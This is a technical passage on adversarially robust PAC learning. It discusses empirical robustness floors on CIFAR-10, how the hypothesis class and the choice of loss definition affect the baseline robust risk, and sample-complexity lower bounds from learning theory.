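Any classifier's robust risk is an upper bound on the baseline. If AutoAttack finds nearly all of the errors, the baseline on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is at most about 0.26. The edge is then at least 0.64, so a small excess loss would be meaningful here. The computed minimum of zero does not raise the lower bound, so the baseline could be anywhere from 0 to 0.26.

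Several findings suggest that a good part of the 0.26 comes from imperfect learning. Better use of data and computing power raised the record by about three points on the same test images and with the same perturbation set. Yang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had much higher robust accuracy on training images than on test images. Dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, narrowed this gap for some methods.

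Bartoldson and colleagues try to estimate what would remain with unlimited resources. They trained networks of different sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted the loss with a formula whose main terms are

$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{M^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $M$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. With perfect synthetic data, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Taken at face value, this assigns about 0.10 of the present loss to a floor and 0.16 to learning.

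That split is uncertain. Their best network took over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train, and they estimate that reaching the plateau would take about $10^{30}$, so the curve is extrapolated far beyond the data. All of the networks also share one architecture and one training method, so networks designed or trained differently might get below the floor.

### Perturbations that change what people see

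To find the cause of the predicted floor, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of the 10,000 test images that their network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the perturbed versions. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

By this rule, 727 images (7.27% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and a majority of the people chose the same wrong class. The others showed no clear object. Assuming people would have labelled the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole perturbed test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

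The agreement between the two numbers is suggestive, but the study is small and all its human raters came from the research team. They classified about 64% of the 2,629 perturbed images correctly, which the paper reports as 25% below their accuracy on the clean versions. They must therefore have misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions too, so the perturbation cannot have caused every human error. On the other hand, the attack was designed to fool the network. An attack designed to fool people might have produced more invalid images, including among the 7,371 that nobody checked.

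Even so, most of the network's errors were on images that the study counts as valid. These 1,902 images account for 19 of the 26 percentage points it lost. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

There is less evidence for other datasets. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studies ImageNet networks trained at a radius of 4/255. The conclusion in its title is a reason not to use a robust network's mistakes in place of human judgements.

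The invalid images are a problem for the definition of robust loss, which requires a classifier to give every point of $U(x)$ the label of $x$. Suppose a permitted perturbation turns a photograph of a horse into an image that people confidently call a deer. To avoid a robust error, a classifier must call that image a horse, which means disagreeing with people.

Human disagreement about the altered horse raises the adversarial Bayes risk only if that image is also within the allowed perturbation of a real photograph of a deer, so that any label for it is wrong for one of the two originals. The CIFAR-10 training set contains no such pair at 8/255. The population may well contain some, especially where the altered image is a convincing deer, but an image that looks like nothing in particular need not be close to any other photograph. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues supports the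 claim that a classifier that judges these images as people do cannot have zero robust loss. This is narrower than their conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark.

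## How the hypothesis class raises the baseline loss

The lowest losses computed from image data allow any classifier. A PAC learner competes only with the members of $H$, and possibly none of them is that good. The baseline loss therefore has two parts:

$$\inf_{h \in H} R_U(h; D) = R_U^* + \Big(\inf_{h \in H} R_U(h; D) - R_U^*\Big).$$

The first term is the adversarial Bayes risk $R_U^*$. The difference in brackets is the class gap, which comes from the limits of $H$. It cannot be negative, and adding classifiers to $H$ never increases it. The class gap accounted for all of the 0.5 baseline for parities on the seven-bit strings and none of the 0.2 baseline for thresholds on uniform inputs.

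### The most accurate classifier need not be the most robust

If $U(x)$ contains $x$ itself, a classifier can make a robust error in two ways. It can mislabel $x$, or it can label $x$ correctly and change its answer somewhere else in $U(x)$. Hence

$$R_U(h; D) = P[h(x) \neq y] + P[h(x) = y \text{ and } h(z) \neq y \text{ for some } z \in U(x)].$$

Minimizing the ordinary loss lowers only the first term. The second term depends on how much probability lies close to the boundary where $h$ changes its label. Moving the boundary to a region with less data can therefore make a classifier more robust, even if it then mislabels some inputs.

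For example, let $x$ be standard normal, let the label be 1 if $x$ is negative and 0 otherwise, and let the adversary shift $x$ by up to $r$. As before, the threshold classifier $h_a$ labels everything below $a$ as 1. The threshold at 0 has zero ordinary risk. The adversary can make it err on the inputs between $-r$ and $r$, so its robust risk is

$$R_U(h_0; D) = \Phi(r) - \Phi(-r) = 2\Phi(r) - 1,$$

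where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The trivial loss is 0.5, and the robust risk passes it when $\Phi(r) = 0.75$, at $r = 0.674$.

Let the threshold be some $a \geq 0$ (negative values give the same results by symmetry). The adversary can make $h_a$ err on an example with label 1 when $x < 0$ and $x + r \geq a$, and on an example with label 0 when $x \geq 0$ and $x - r < a$.

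- If $a \leq r$, these errors fill the interval from $a - r$ to $a + r$, and the robust risk is $\Phi(a+r) - \Phi(a-r)$. The interval always has length $2r$. As $a$ grows, it moves away from the peak of the normal curve, so the risk falls.
- If $a \geq r$, the classifier is robustly correct on every example with label 1 but errs on all inputs from 0 to $a + r$. The robust risk is $\Phi(a+r) - \tfrac12$, which rises with $a$.

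The minimum is therefore at $a = r$, or equally at $a = -r$:

$$\min_a R_U(h_a; D) = \Phi(2r) - \tfrac12.$$

This is below 0.5 for every $r$, because $\Phi(2r)$ is below 1.

| Shift $r$ | Robust risk, threshold at 0 | Robust risk, threshold at $r$ | Ordinary risk, threshold at $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.341 | 0.191 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.477 | 0.341 |

At $r = 1$, moving the threshold from 0 to 1 raises the ordinary risk from 0 to 0.341 but lowers the robust risk from 0.683 to 0.477. The most accurate threshold, at 0, therefore has a higher robust risk than a constant classifier, while the most robust threshold, at 1, has a robust risk 0.023 lower than the constant's. In the earlier example of two Gaussian clouds, the threshold at 0 was both the most accurate and, up to $r = 1$, the most robust, because few inputs lie between the clouds, whereas here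 the data are densest where the label changes.

No classifier outside the class does better than the threshold at $r$. We can pair each negative input $-u$ between $-2r$ and 0 with the positive input $v$ for which the interval from 0 to $v$ has the same probability as the interval from $u$ to $2r$. The interval from 0 to $2r - u$ is as long as the one from $u$ to $2r$ but closer to the peak of the density, so it has at least as much probability. Hence $v \leq 2r - u$, and the paired inputs are at most $2r$ apart. The pairs cover a share $2\Phi(2r) - 1$ of the inputs with each label, and the optimal-transport formula gives an adversarial Bayes risk of at least half that, which is $\Phi(2r) - \tfrac12$.

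The class of all thresholds therefore has no class gap. A smaller class can raise the baseline loss very little against a weak adversary but substantially against a stronger one. For example, if $H$ contains only the threshold at 0, the gap is below 0.001 at $r = 0.1$, about 0.04 at $r = 0.5$ and about 0.21 at $r = 1$.

*On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) recounts that many papers using this loss stress the incompatibility of robustness and accuracy. But Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, and later Chowdhury and Urner, argued that the two goals should not conflict and proposed adaptive notions of robustness. In the threshold example, the conflict arises because the loss requires label 0 on an input that the adversary has shifted from 0.05 to $-0.05$, although an unaltered input at $-0.05$ has label 1.

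### The two-label condition

The earlier test for whether any distribution has a positive edge also determines whether the realizable guarantee ever requires the learner to tell two labels apart. Among distributions with finite support (finitely many different examples), a robustly realizable one with both labels exists if and only if some $h$ in $H$ gives label 1 to all of $U(x_1)$ and label 0 to all of $U(x_0)$, for some inputs $x_1$ and $x_0$.

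One direction is immediate. If such an $h$ exists, it has zero robust risk on the distribution that generates $(x_1, 1)$ and $(x_0, 0)$ with probability $1/2$ each.

For the other direction, suppose that $D$ has finite support containing both labels, and that $h$ has zero robust risk on $D$. Every example in the support has positive probability, so $h$ must be robustly correct on all of them, since a robust error on any one would make the robust risk positive. The support contains some $(x_1, 1)$ and some $(x_0, 0)$, so $h$ gives label 1 to all of $U(x_1)$ and label 0 to all of $U(x_0)$, which is the condition.

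If no member of $H$ satisfies this condition, every robustly realizable distribution has a single label. A constant classifier then has zero robust risk, so the edge is zero.

Two slightly different definitions of realizability also become equivalent when the support is finite. Montasser and colleagues (2019) call a distribution realizable if some member of $H$ has zero robust risk, while Hanneke and Shaeiri require only that the infimum of the robust risk over $H$ be zero. With finite support, the robust risk takes only finitely many values, so some member attains the infimum. The condition is also necessary for infinite supports, because if the infimum is zero, some member has a robust risk below the frequency of the rarer label and must therefore be robustly correct on at least one example of each label.

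When a pair fails the condition, the cause can be $U$ or $H$. If all perturbation sets overlap pairwise, no classifier can satisfy the condition. If two of them are disjoint, the class of all functions satisfies it, so any failure comes from $H$. Parities against a one-bit adversary fail because of $H$, since the strings 0000000 and 1111111 have disjoint perturbation sets.

The condition is necessary for learning to be non-trivial, but not sufficient. A class containing only the threshold at 0 satisfies it but leaves the learner no choice of hypothesis.

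### Counting robust choices

The VC dimension is the largest number of points that $H$ can label in every possible way. The closest robust analogue would be the largest $k$ for which there are inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $y_1, \dots, y_k$, some member of $H$ gives label $y_i$ to the whole perturbation set $U(x_i)$ for every $i$. For halfspaces and Euclidean balls, this number equals the fat-shattering dimension, a standard measure of shattering with a margin.

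Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that this count must be finite for a class to be robustly learnable, but that even a count of zero does not guarantee learnability. Their counterexample has infinitely many pairs of closed balls, $U(a_i)$ and $U(b_i)$, that touch at a single point $u_i$. Balls from different pairs do not meet. Every member of $H$ gives label 1 to the rest of $U(a_i)$ and label 0 to the rest of $U(b_i)$, and the members label the touching points in every possible way. (The paper's appendix reverses two of the signs.) No ball can be all 1 under one member and all 0 under another, because $U(a_i)$ is never all 0 and $U(b_i)$ is never all 1, so the count is zero. The class is still not robustly learnable, because a distribution may contain $a_i$ or $b_i$, and a learner that has seen neither can only guess the label of $u_i$.

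The robust shattering dimension, from the same paper, counts choices of this kind. $H$ robustly shatters the points $u_1, \dots, u_k$ if there are inputs $a_i$ and $b_i$ with $u_i$ in both $U(a_i)$ and $U(b_i)$ such that, for every choice of labels $y_1, \dots, y_k$, some $h$ in $H$

- gives label 1 to all of $U(a_i)$ for each $i$ with $y_i = 1$, and
- gives label 0 to all of $U(b_i)$ for each $i$ with $y_i = 0$.

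The dimension is the largest $k$ for which this is possible. It is at most the VC dimension, because the same classifiers label $u_1, \dots, u_k$ in every way. It is also at least the largest number of whole perturbation sets that the class can label in every way, because $a_i$ and $b_i$ may be the same input. The dimension is infinite in the counterexample with touching balls.

If the dimension is at least 2, the class satisfies the two-label condition with $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 0$. The reverse is not true, since the class with only the threshold at 0 satisfies the condition but has dimension 0.

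If the robust shattering dimension is $k$, any learner needs on the order of $k/\varepsilon$ examples in the realizable case and $k/\varepsilon^2$ in the agnostic case. To see why in the realizable case, take $k = 101$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. For each $i$, a coin flip determines whether the distribution contains $a_i$ with label 1 or $b_i$ with label 0. The first input has probability 0.92, and each of the other 100 has probability 0.0008. A learner given 312 examples draws about 25 of them from those 100 inputs on average, so it almost always misses at least 50 of the inputs. On each missed input the adversary submits $u_i$, and the learner mislabels it half the time. The average robust risk in these cases is therefore at least $50 \times 0.0008 \times \tfrac12 = 0.02$, twice the tolerance, although every one of these distributions is robustly realizable.

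The 2019 theorem adds a term of order $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ to the realizable bound and states it for every $H$ and $U$. But the proof of this term uses two robustly shattered points, and without them the bound can be false. If $U(x) = X$ and $H$ contains both constants, the dimension is 1, and a single example is enough in the realizable case for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid the problem by claiming matching lower bounds only "for non-trivial concept classes". In learning theory this phrase usually excludes classes with a single member and classes with two members that disagree everywhere, such as the two constants. This condition concerns the number of examples a learner needs, so a class can satisfy it and still have a baseline no lower than the trivial loss.

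### A dimension that characterizes learnability

A finite robust shattering dimension is necessary for learnability, but in 2022 Montasser and colleagues conjectured that it is not sufficient. In 2024 Gourdeau and colleagues showed that if the learner and the classifiers it outputs must be computable, a computable version of the dimension can be finite for a class that no such learner can learn. Their result makes the conjecture more plausible but doesn't settle it, because a class may be learnable without being computably learnable.

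The 2022 paper gives a different dimension that is both necessary and sufficient, based on the global one-inclusion graph. For a sample size $n$, each vertex is a dataset of $n$ labelled examples on which some member of $H$ makes no robust error. The graph links two datasets if they share $n - 1$ examples and the two remaining examples have opposite labels and a common perturbation $z$. A learner trained on the shared examples could then give $z$ either label and still agree with some member of $H$.

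In these cases, a learner's predictions direct each link towards the dataset whose label the learner predicts. After training on all but one of a dataset's $n$ examples, the learner could make a robust error on the remaining example exactly when at least one of that example's links points away from the dataset. If every dataset has at most $q$ such examples, the learner's expected robust risk with $n - 1$ examples is at most $q/n$ on every robustly realizable distribution.

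The global one-inclusion dimension is the largest $n$ for which, in some finite part of the graph, every choice of directions leaves a dataset with at least $n/3$ such examples. Montasser and colleagues prove that $H$ is robustly learnable with respect to $U$ if and only if this dimension is finite. If the dimension is $g$, the sample size is of order $g/\varepsilon$ in the realizable case, and order $g/\varepsilon^2$ suffices in the agnostic case, both up to logarithmic factors and a term for $\delta$. For every $H$ and $U$, a learner that uses the best directions and $2n - 1$ examples has a worst-case expected robust risk at most four times the lowest that any learner can achieve with $n$ examples.

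They also conjectured that $g$ is at most a constant times the VC dimension, which Montasser proved in 2026. But $g$ is hard to work with. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) notes that the graph may have infinitely many vertices and links, and that a simpler characterization "remains elusive".

The dimension does not depend on the baseline loss, because every vertex is a dataset on which some member of $H$ has zero robust loss. A low dimension can occur with either the highest or the lowest possible baseline. Suppose $U(x) = X$ and $H$ contains all functions. Then a dataset is a vertex only if all its labels are the same. For $n > 1$, two such datasets that share an example must have the same label throughout, so the graph has no links and the dimension is at most 1. If $H$ is instead the class of halfspaces through the origin, the graph has no vertices,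 and the baseline is 1 on every distribution. The triples from the earlier construction also give a graph without links, but there the baseline is zero whenever the data are robustly realizable.

### Infinite VC dimension with a useful baseline

The example with $U(x) = X$ and the class of all functions shows that robust learnability does not require finite VC dimension, but only because there is nothing to learn. The 2022 paper shows the same in a case where there is something to learn. It uses halfspaces through the origin and lets the adversary change all but the first $d$ of infinitely many coordinates.

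A halfspace that gives any weight to an unprotected coordinate has robust risk 1, because the adversary can make that coordinate large enough, in either direction, to decide the label. The other halfspaces in $H$ use only the $d$ protected coordinates, so the adversary cannot affect them. The class satisfies the two-label condition because the halfspace that depends only on the first coordinate gives label 1 to every perturbation of an input where that coordinate is 1, and label 0 to every perturbation of one where it is $-1$.

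The VC dimension is infinite, but the robust shattering dimension is $d$. Two perturbation sets overlap only if the inputs agree on all protected coordinates, and then the two sets are identical. Robust shattering therefore reduces to ordinary shattering by halfspaces in $d$ dimensions. Montasser and colleagues observe that for $n > 3d$ the graph's edges can be directed so that each dataset has at most $d$ errors, so the global one-inclusion dimension is at most $3d$.

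The number of examples needed is thus about proportional to $d$ for every distribution, but the baseline loss can be anything from 0 to 0.5 or more. The following three examples assume that $d$ is at least 2 and the coordinates are independent standard normal variables, and they differ in how the labels are assigned.

| Label 1 if | Adversarial Bayes risk | Class gap | Baseline loss |
|---|---|---|---|
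| coordinate 1 is positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| coordinates 1 and 2 have the same sign | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| coordinate $d+1$ is positive | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the label depends on whether coordinates 1 and 2 have the same sign, a classifier that multiplies them has zero robust risk, because the adversary cannot change either one. Every halfspace in the protected coordinates is wrong exactly half the time, because reversing the signs of all those coordinates changes the halfspace's output but not the label, and leaves the input distribution unchanged.

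When the label depends on coordinate $d+1$, the halfspace that uses this coordinate has zero ordinary risk but robust risk 1. No classifier of any kind has robust risk below 0.5, because the adversary can set all unprotected coordinates to zero and the protected ones carry no information about the label.

Changing the hypothesis class can reduce only the part of the baseline loss that comes from the class gap. In one example, the label depends on whether coordinates 1 and 2 have the same sign. Replacing the halfspaces with classifiers that take the sign of a quadratic form in the protected coordinates (a weighted sum of products of two coordinates) lowers the baseline from 0.5 to 0. With $d = 100$, this raises the VC dimension in those coordinates from 100 to 5,050, so the worst-case sample size grows about fiftyfold. If the label depends on coordinate $d+1$ instead, the same change does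 not lower the baseline.

A class with finite VC dimension can also have a high baseline. With standard normal inputs and shifts of up to 1, the class that contains only the threshold at 0 has VC dimension 0 and a baseline of 0.683. The class of all thresholds has VC dimension 1 and a baseline of 0.477, and the class of all functions has the same baseline but infinite VC dimension. The class of parities of $n$ bits is finite, so its VC dimension is finite, yet its baseline against a one-bit adversary is never below the trivial loss. The VC dimension depends only on how the class can label individual points, so it does not capture the effect of $U$ and $D$ on the baseline.

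## How the definition of the loss changes the baseline

The robust loss treats the original input's label as correct for every altered version of that input. Under this loss, a parity function has a robust risk of 1 even when it generated the labels itself. An alternative loss takes the correct answer to be the value, at the altered input, of the function that generated the labels. That function then always has zero loss, so the baseline is zero whenever it belongs to $H$. But the training data may not determine the function's values at altered inputs, and a learner may then need exponentially many examples, or no number may be enough.

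### Which label is correct after the change

Suppose that a function $c$, the target concept, labels every input without noise, so that $y = c(x)$. The robust risk used so far is then

$$R_U(h; D) = P_{x \sim D}[h(z) \neq c(x) \text{ for some } z \in U(x)].$$

The alternative replaces $c(x)$ with $c(z)$:

$$R_E(h; D) = P_{x \sim D}[h(z) \neq c(z) \text{ for some } z \in U(x)].$$

Gourdeau and colleagues call $R_U$ the "constant-in-the-ball" risk because it is zero only if $h$ is constant on each perturbation set. They call $R_E$ the "exact-in-the-ball" risk because it is zero only if $h$ matches $c$ everywhere on each perturbation set. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) calls $R_E$ the error-region risk. The error region is the set of inputs on which $h$ and $c$ disagree, and the adversary succeeds if it can move $x$ into that region.

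The two risks can differ by 1 even when the hypothesis is the target itself. Let the inputs be uniformly random strings of $n$ bits, let the target $c$ return the first bit, and let the adversary flip one bit. Flipping the first bit always changes the output of $c$, so $c$ has robust risk 1. Its error-region risk is 0 because $c$ agrees with itself on every input.

| Classifier | Robust risk | Error-region risk |
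|---|---|---|
| First bit (the target) | 1 | 0 |
| Constant 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Constant 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

If $H$ consists of these three functions, changing from the robust loss to the error-region loss lowers the baseline from 0.5 to 0, and the best classifier becomes the target instead of a constant. The constants do worse than before because the adversary can always set the first bit to 1, where the constant 0 is wrong, or to 0, where the constant 1 is wrong. So a constant's error-region risk, unlike its robust risk, depends on the perturbation set.

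The same reversal occurs for targets that are much less sensitive than parities. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 if all bits in a chosen set are 1, and 0 otherwise. With five chosen bits and uniform inputs, the constant 0 has a robust risk of 1/32, or 0.03. The target has a robust risk of 6/32, or 0.19, because the adversary can make it err when all five bits are 1 or when exactly one of them is 0. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that the constant 0 has a lower robust risk than the target for every non-constant monotone conjunction under the uniform distribution.

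The two losses differ only where the target changes its label within a perturbation set. Assume that the adversary may leave any input unchanged, and let $\tau$ be the probability that $c$ gives both labels to points in $U(x)$. On all other inputs $c(z) = c(x)$ for every $z$ in $U(x)$, so the two losses are equal for every classifier. Hence

$$|R_U(h; D) - R_E(h; D)| \leq \tau.$$

Diochnos and colleagues say that the two definitions coincide for many natural distributions, such as images, because sufficiently small changes usually leave a person's judgement the same. Exceptions occur at the radii that researchers test. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues' raters saw another class or no clear object in some altered CIFAR-10 images. If the raters' choice defined $c$, a network that chose the same class would be correct. Where the raters saw no clear object, nobody could say what $c(z)$ is.

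In general, a learner can compute a classifier's robust loss on a training sample using only the label $c(x)$ of each training input. To compute the error-region loss, it would have to know $c$ at every point of $U(x)$. The error-region loss also presupposes a target, so it does not directly apply when identical inputs can have different labels.

### Moving loss from the baseline to the excess

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody justify the error-region loss in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning under Evasion and Hybrid Attacks*, a later version of their paper, with the earlier objection to the robust loss. The objection is that with a large perturbation set, even the best classifier may have a risk near 1, "making the job of agnostic learning trivial (to output anything)". Under the error-region loss, a learner that recovers the target has zero risk against any adversary.

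Whether it can recover the target is another matter. Take again inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 1 below 0.5, and an adversary who can shift them by up to 0.1. Suppose the learner outputs a threshold slightly off the true one:

| Learner's threshold | Ordinary risk | Robust risk | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.501 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.201 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

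The lowest robust risk of any threshold is 0.2, so all three outputs have zero excess loss under the robust definition. Under the error-region definition, the baseline is 0, and a threshold of 0.501 has an excess loss of 0.201. This threshold and the target disagree only on inputs between 0.5 and 0.501, but the adversary can move any input between 0.4 and 0.601 into that interval.

More data doesn't help, because if the true threshold can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, any finite sample leaves an interval of possible values. The learner's output can be correct everywhere for at most one of them. For all the others, it is wrong at some point in the interval, and the adversary can reach that point from at least 20% of the inputs. So unless the learner hits the true threshold exactly, its total loss is at least 0.2 under either definition. That loss counts as baseline under the robust definition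 and as excess under the error-region definition.

Diochnos and colleagues make a similar remark about halfspaces but add that it is unrealistic, since computers store numbers with finite precision. This makes the class finite, so a learner eventually identifies the target. Their main theorem is about how many examples this takes.

### One flipped bit is enough to prevent learning

Gourdeau, Kanade, Kwiatkowska and Worrell define efficient robust learning for strings of $n$ bits. A learner achieves this for a class if, for every target in the class and every distribution over strings, its output has error-region risk below $\varepsilon$ with probability above $1 - \delta$. The number of examples may grow only polynomially in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the size of the target's description. The learner may be improper and use any amount of computation.

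Gourdeau and colleagues call a class trivial if, for each $n$, it contains at most two functions and, if there are two, they differ on every input. For example, the two constant functions form a trivial class, and so do "the first bit" and "the opposite of the first bit". They prove that, if the adversary can flip a single bit, a class is efficiently robustly learnable on all distributions if and only if it is trivial.

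Trivial classes are easy because one example identifies the target everywhere. To see why no others are learnable, note that every non-trivial class contains two functions $c_1$ and $c_2$ that agree on some string and disagree on another. (If the class has three or more functions, two of them must agree on any given string.) Change the first string into the second one bit at a time. At some step the functions go from agreeing to disagreeing, so there are two strings $z$ and $z'$, one flip apart, with

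$$c_1(z) = c_2(z) \quad \text{and} \quad c_1(z') \neq c_2(z').$$

Suppose the distribution always produces $z$. The training examples are then the same whether the target is $c_1$ or $c_2$, so the learner's output $h$ does not depend on the target. But $h$ can match only one of them at $z'$, and the adversary can always submit $z'$. So for at least one of the two targets, the learner has error-region risk 1 however many examples it receives, whereas ordinary learning on this distribution takes one example.

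It may seem unfair to judge a learner at an input that never occurs. The original proof therefore uses a distribution in which every string has positive probability. Each bit that affects $c_1$ or $c_2$ has its value from $z$, except with a tiny probability $\eta$, and the remaining bits are fair coin flips. With $n = 100$, $\eta = 10^{-10}$ and a million examples, the expected number of deviating bits in the whole sample is at most

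$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10^{-10} = 0.01.$$

So with probability at least 99%, no example distinguishes the two targets. A new input also almost always matches $z$ on all the relevant bits, and the adversary then needs to flip only one bit to reach a string on which the targets disagree. The learner's risk, averaged over the two targets, is at least about 0.495. The same holds for any polynomial number of examples if $\eta$ is small enough. Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), notes that non-trivial classes remain unlearnable even with unlimited data, as the one-string distribution shows.

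In both constructions nearly all examples have the same label, but that is not essential. In another example by Gourdeau and colleagues, the first two bits of every string are equal and the target is either the first bit or the second, so no sample can show which one it is. If the adversary flips one of these bits, the two targets disagree and any classifier is wrong for one of them. Its error-region risk therefore averages at least 0.5 over the two targets. If the two bits are equally often 0 and 1, a constant classifier has a robust risk of 0.5. This is the lowest possible, because the adversary can change strings that start with 00 or 11 into the same string starting with 01. As with the thresholds, changing the definition does not remove the loss.

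The theorem is strong evidence against using the error-region loss for guarantees that hold on all distributions. In the 2019 version, Gourdeau and colleagues suggested more broadly, based on their negative results, that requiring correctness in a whole ball around each input may be "asking for too much".

### Distributions on which learning is possible

The bad distributions all keep the learner from seeing strings that the adversary can easily reach. Gourdeau and colleagues exclude such distributions with a smoothness condition. A distribution is $\alpha$-log-Lipschitz if flipping one bit of a string changes its probability by at most a factor of $\alpha$. The uniform distribution has $\alpha = 1$. Under this condition, each bit takes either value with probability at least $1/(1+\alpha)$, whatever the other bits are.

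Parities are easy to learn robustly under the error-region loss, although no learner can make them robust under the original loss. Two different parities disagree on at least a fraction $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the inputs, or at least half if the distribution is uniform. An ordinary proper learner with an error tolerance below this fraction must therefore return the target, so its error-region risk is zero even if the adversary can flip all $n$ bits.

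Monotone conjunctions are harder, and here the adversary's budget matters. The standard learner starts with the conjunction of all $n$ bits and removes every bit that is 0 in some example with label 1. The 2019 proof considers short and long targets separately. Two examples with 128 uniform bits and an adversary who can flip 7 of them show the idea:

- If the target has 7 bits, one example in 128 has label 1. Each unnecessary bit is 0 in half of those, so about 2,420 examples are enough to remove all unnecessary bits with 99% probability. The learner then has the target exactly.
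- If the target has 40 bits, the learner may never see an example with label 1. But the adversary can make the target output 1 only if at most 7 of the 40 bits are 0, which has a probability of about 0.00002. The learner's conjunction includes all 40 bits, so it too outputs 0 everywhere else that the adversary can reach.

In the first case, the learner has found a function that is useful at every input. In the second case, the constant 0 would do just as well, so the guarantee is true but is little evidence of learning.

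In general, polynomially many examples suffice against an adversary who can flip on the order of $\log n$ bits. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this to decision lists, which are sequences of rules such as "if bit 3 is 1, output 0; otherwise, if bit 8 is 0, output 1". A learned list with small enough ordinary error agrees with the target on every input that both lists decide within their first $d$ rules. An adversary with a logarithmic budget can rarely find an altered input that either list leaves undecided after $d$ rules. The 2021 paper covers rules that test one or two bits, as well as some larger ones. Gourdeau's thesis covers rules with any fixed number of bits.

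### Exponential lower bounds on natural distributions

Even for monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution, the number of examples needed grows at least exponentially with the budget. Gourdeau's thesis proves that, for any $\kappa < 2$ and a large enough budget of $b$ flips, a learner needs at least $2^{\kappa b}$ examples. The proof uses two conjunctions that each use $2b$ bits and share none.

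Let $b = 10$, so that each conjunction has 20 bits and outputs 1 on about one string in a million. With 300,000 examples, there is a 56% chance that both conjunctions output 0 on every example, in which case the learner cannot tell which one is the target. The constant 0 then makes no errors on the sample and has an ordinary risk of one in a million. But with probability 0.59, a random string has at least ten 1s among the target's 20 bits, and the adversary can set the remaining bits to 1 and make the target output 1. The constant's error-region risk is therefore 0.59. A hypothesis chosen to have low error-region risk for one of the two possible targets can have high risk for the other, and whatever the learner does, its expected error-region risk stays above 0.1.

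Under the robust loss, by contrast, the constant 0 has a risk of one in a million and is nearly impossible to improve on. It satisfies the definition with an edge of almost zero.

Diochnos and colleagues prove exponential lower bounds for a wide range of distributions, using the fact that in high dimensions almost every input lies fairly close to any set that isn't extremely small. They describe this property for normal distributions, uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, and strings of independent bits, among others. The argument has two steps:

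1. **The learner makes some ordinary errors.** Choose two targets that differ on a fraction $1/(100m)$ of the inputs. With 99% probability, $m$ examples all miss that region. The learner then cannot tell the targets apart, so for at least one of them its ordinary risk is at least $1/(200m)$ with a probability of 0.49 or more.
2. **The adversary reaches those errors from almost everywhere.** Because of the concentration property, a moderate change can move 99% of all inputs into the error region.

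For standard normal inputs and halfspaces, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if the error region has probability $p$, the inputs within distance $t$ of it have probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) + t)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With a million examples, $p$ is at least $5 \times 10^{-9}$, so at least 99% of inputs are within distance 8.1 of the error region. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical input has length 100, so this distance is about 8% of its length. With a million times as much data, the distance only increases to 10.1.

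In the units of Diochnos and colleagues, where a typical input has length about $n$, an adversary with budget $\rho n$ forces a sample size of at least

$$2^{\Omega(\rho^2 n)}.$$

Learning that withstands every budget growing more slowly than $n$ therefore takes exponentially many examples, although ordinary learning of halfspaces takes a number polynomial in $n$. The bound applies even to learners that only have to get the risk below 0.9 and may fail to do so with probability up to 0.49. A classifier that outputs random bits would have a risk of 0.5, so the bound for randomized classifiers uses 0.49 in place of 0.9. For halfspaces with normally distributed inputs, the bound holds for at least half of all possible targets.

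At a distance of 8.1, changing back to the robust loss would not produce a useful classifier either. The adversary can move almost every input across the target's boundary. By the earlier formula for standard normal inputs, $\Phi(2r) - \tfrac12$, the lowest robust risk of any classifier is 0.5 to many decimal places. A constant classifier has almost exactly this risk without any learning.

### Why the VC theorems still hold

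These negative results are consistent with the positive VC theorems, which also cover halfspaces. The VC theorems bound only the learner's excess risk over a robust baseline, which may itself be high. Under the error-region loss, the baseline is zero, so the learner's whole risk must be below $\varepsilon$.

Montasser and colleagues' 2019 learner adds every permitted perturbation of each training input to the sample, with that input's label. These labels are correct by definition under the robust loss but may be wrong under the error-region loss. As Gourdeau's thesis points out, the learner would need knowledge from outside the training sample to correct them.

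"Realizable" also has two meanings. Gourdeau et al. and Diochnos et al. use it to mean that some function in the class generates the labels. In the VC theorems, it means that some member of $H$ has zero robust risk. The first-bit example is realizable only in the first sense.

If the target never changes its label within a perturbation set ($\tau = 0$), the two losses are equal, and so are the two meanings for that target. The VC theorems then guarantee a small error-region risk as well. More generally, suppose that $c$ is in $H$. Its own robust risk is $\tau$, so the robust baseline is at most $\tau$, and a learner with robust excess at most $\varepsilon$ has

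$$R_E(h; D) \leq R_U(h; D) + \tau \leq 2\tau + \varepsilon.$$

In the hard examples above, $\tau$ is large, at 1 for the first-bit function and 0.59 for the 20-bit conjunction. For thresholds with uniform inputs, it is 0.2.

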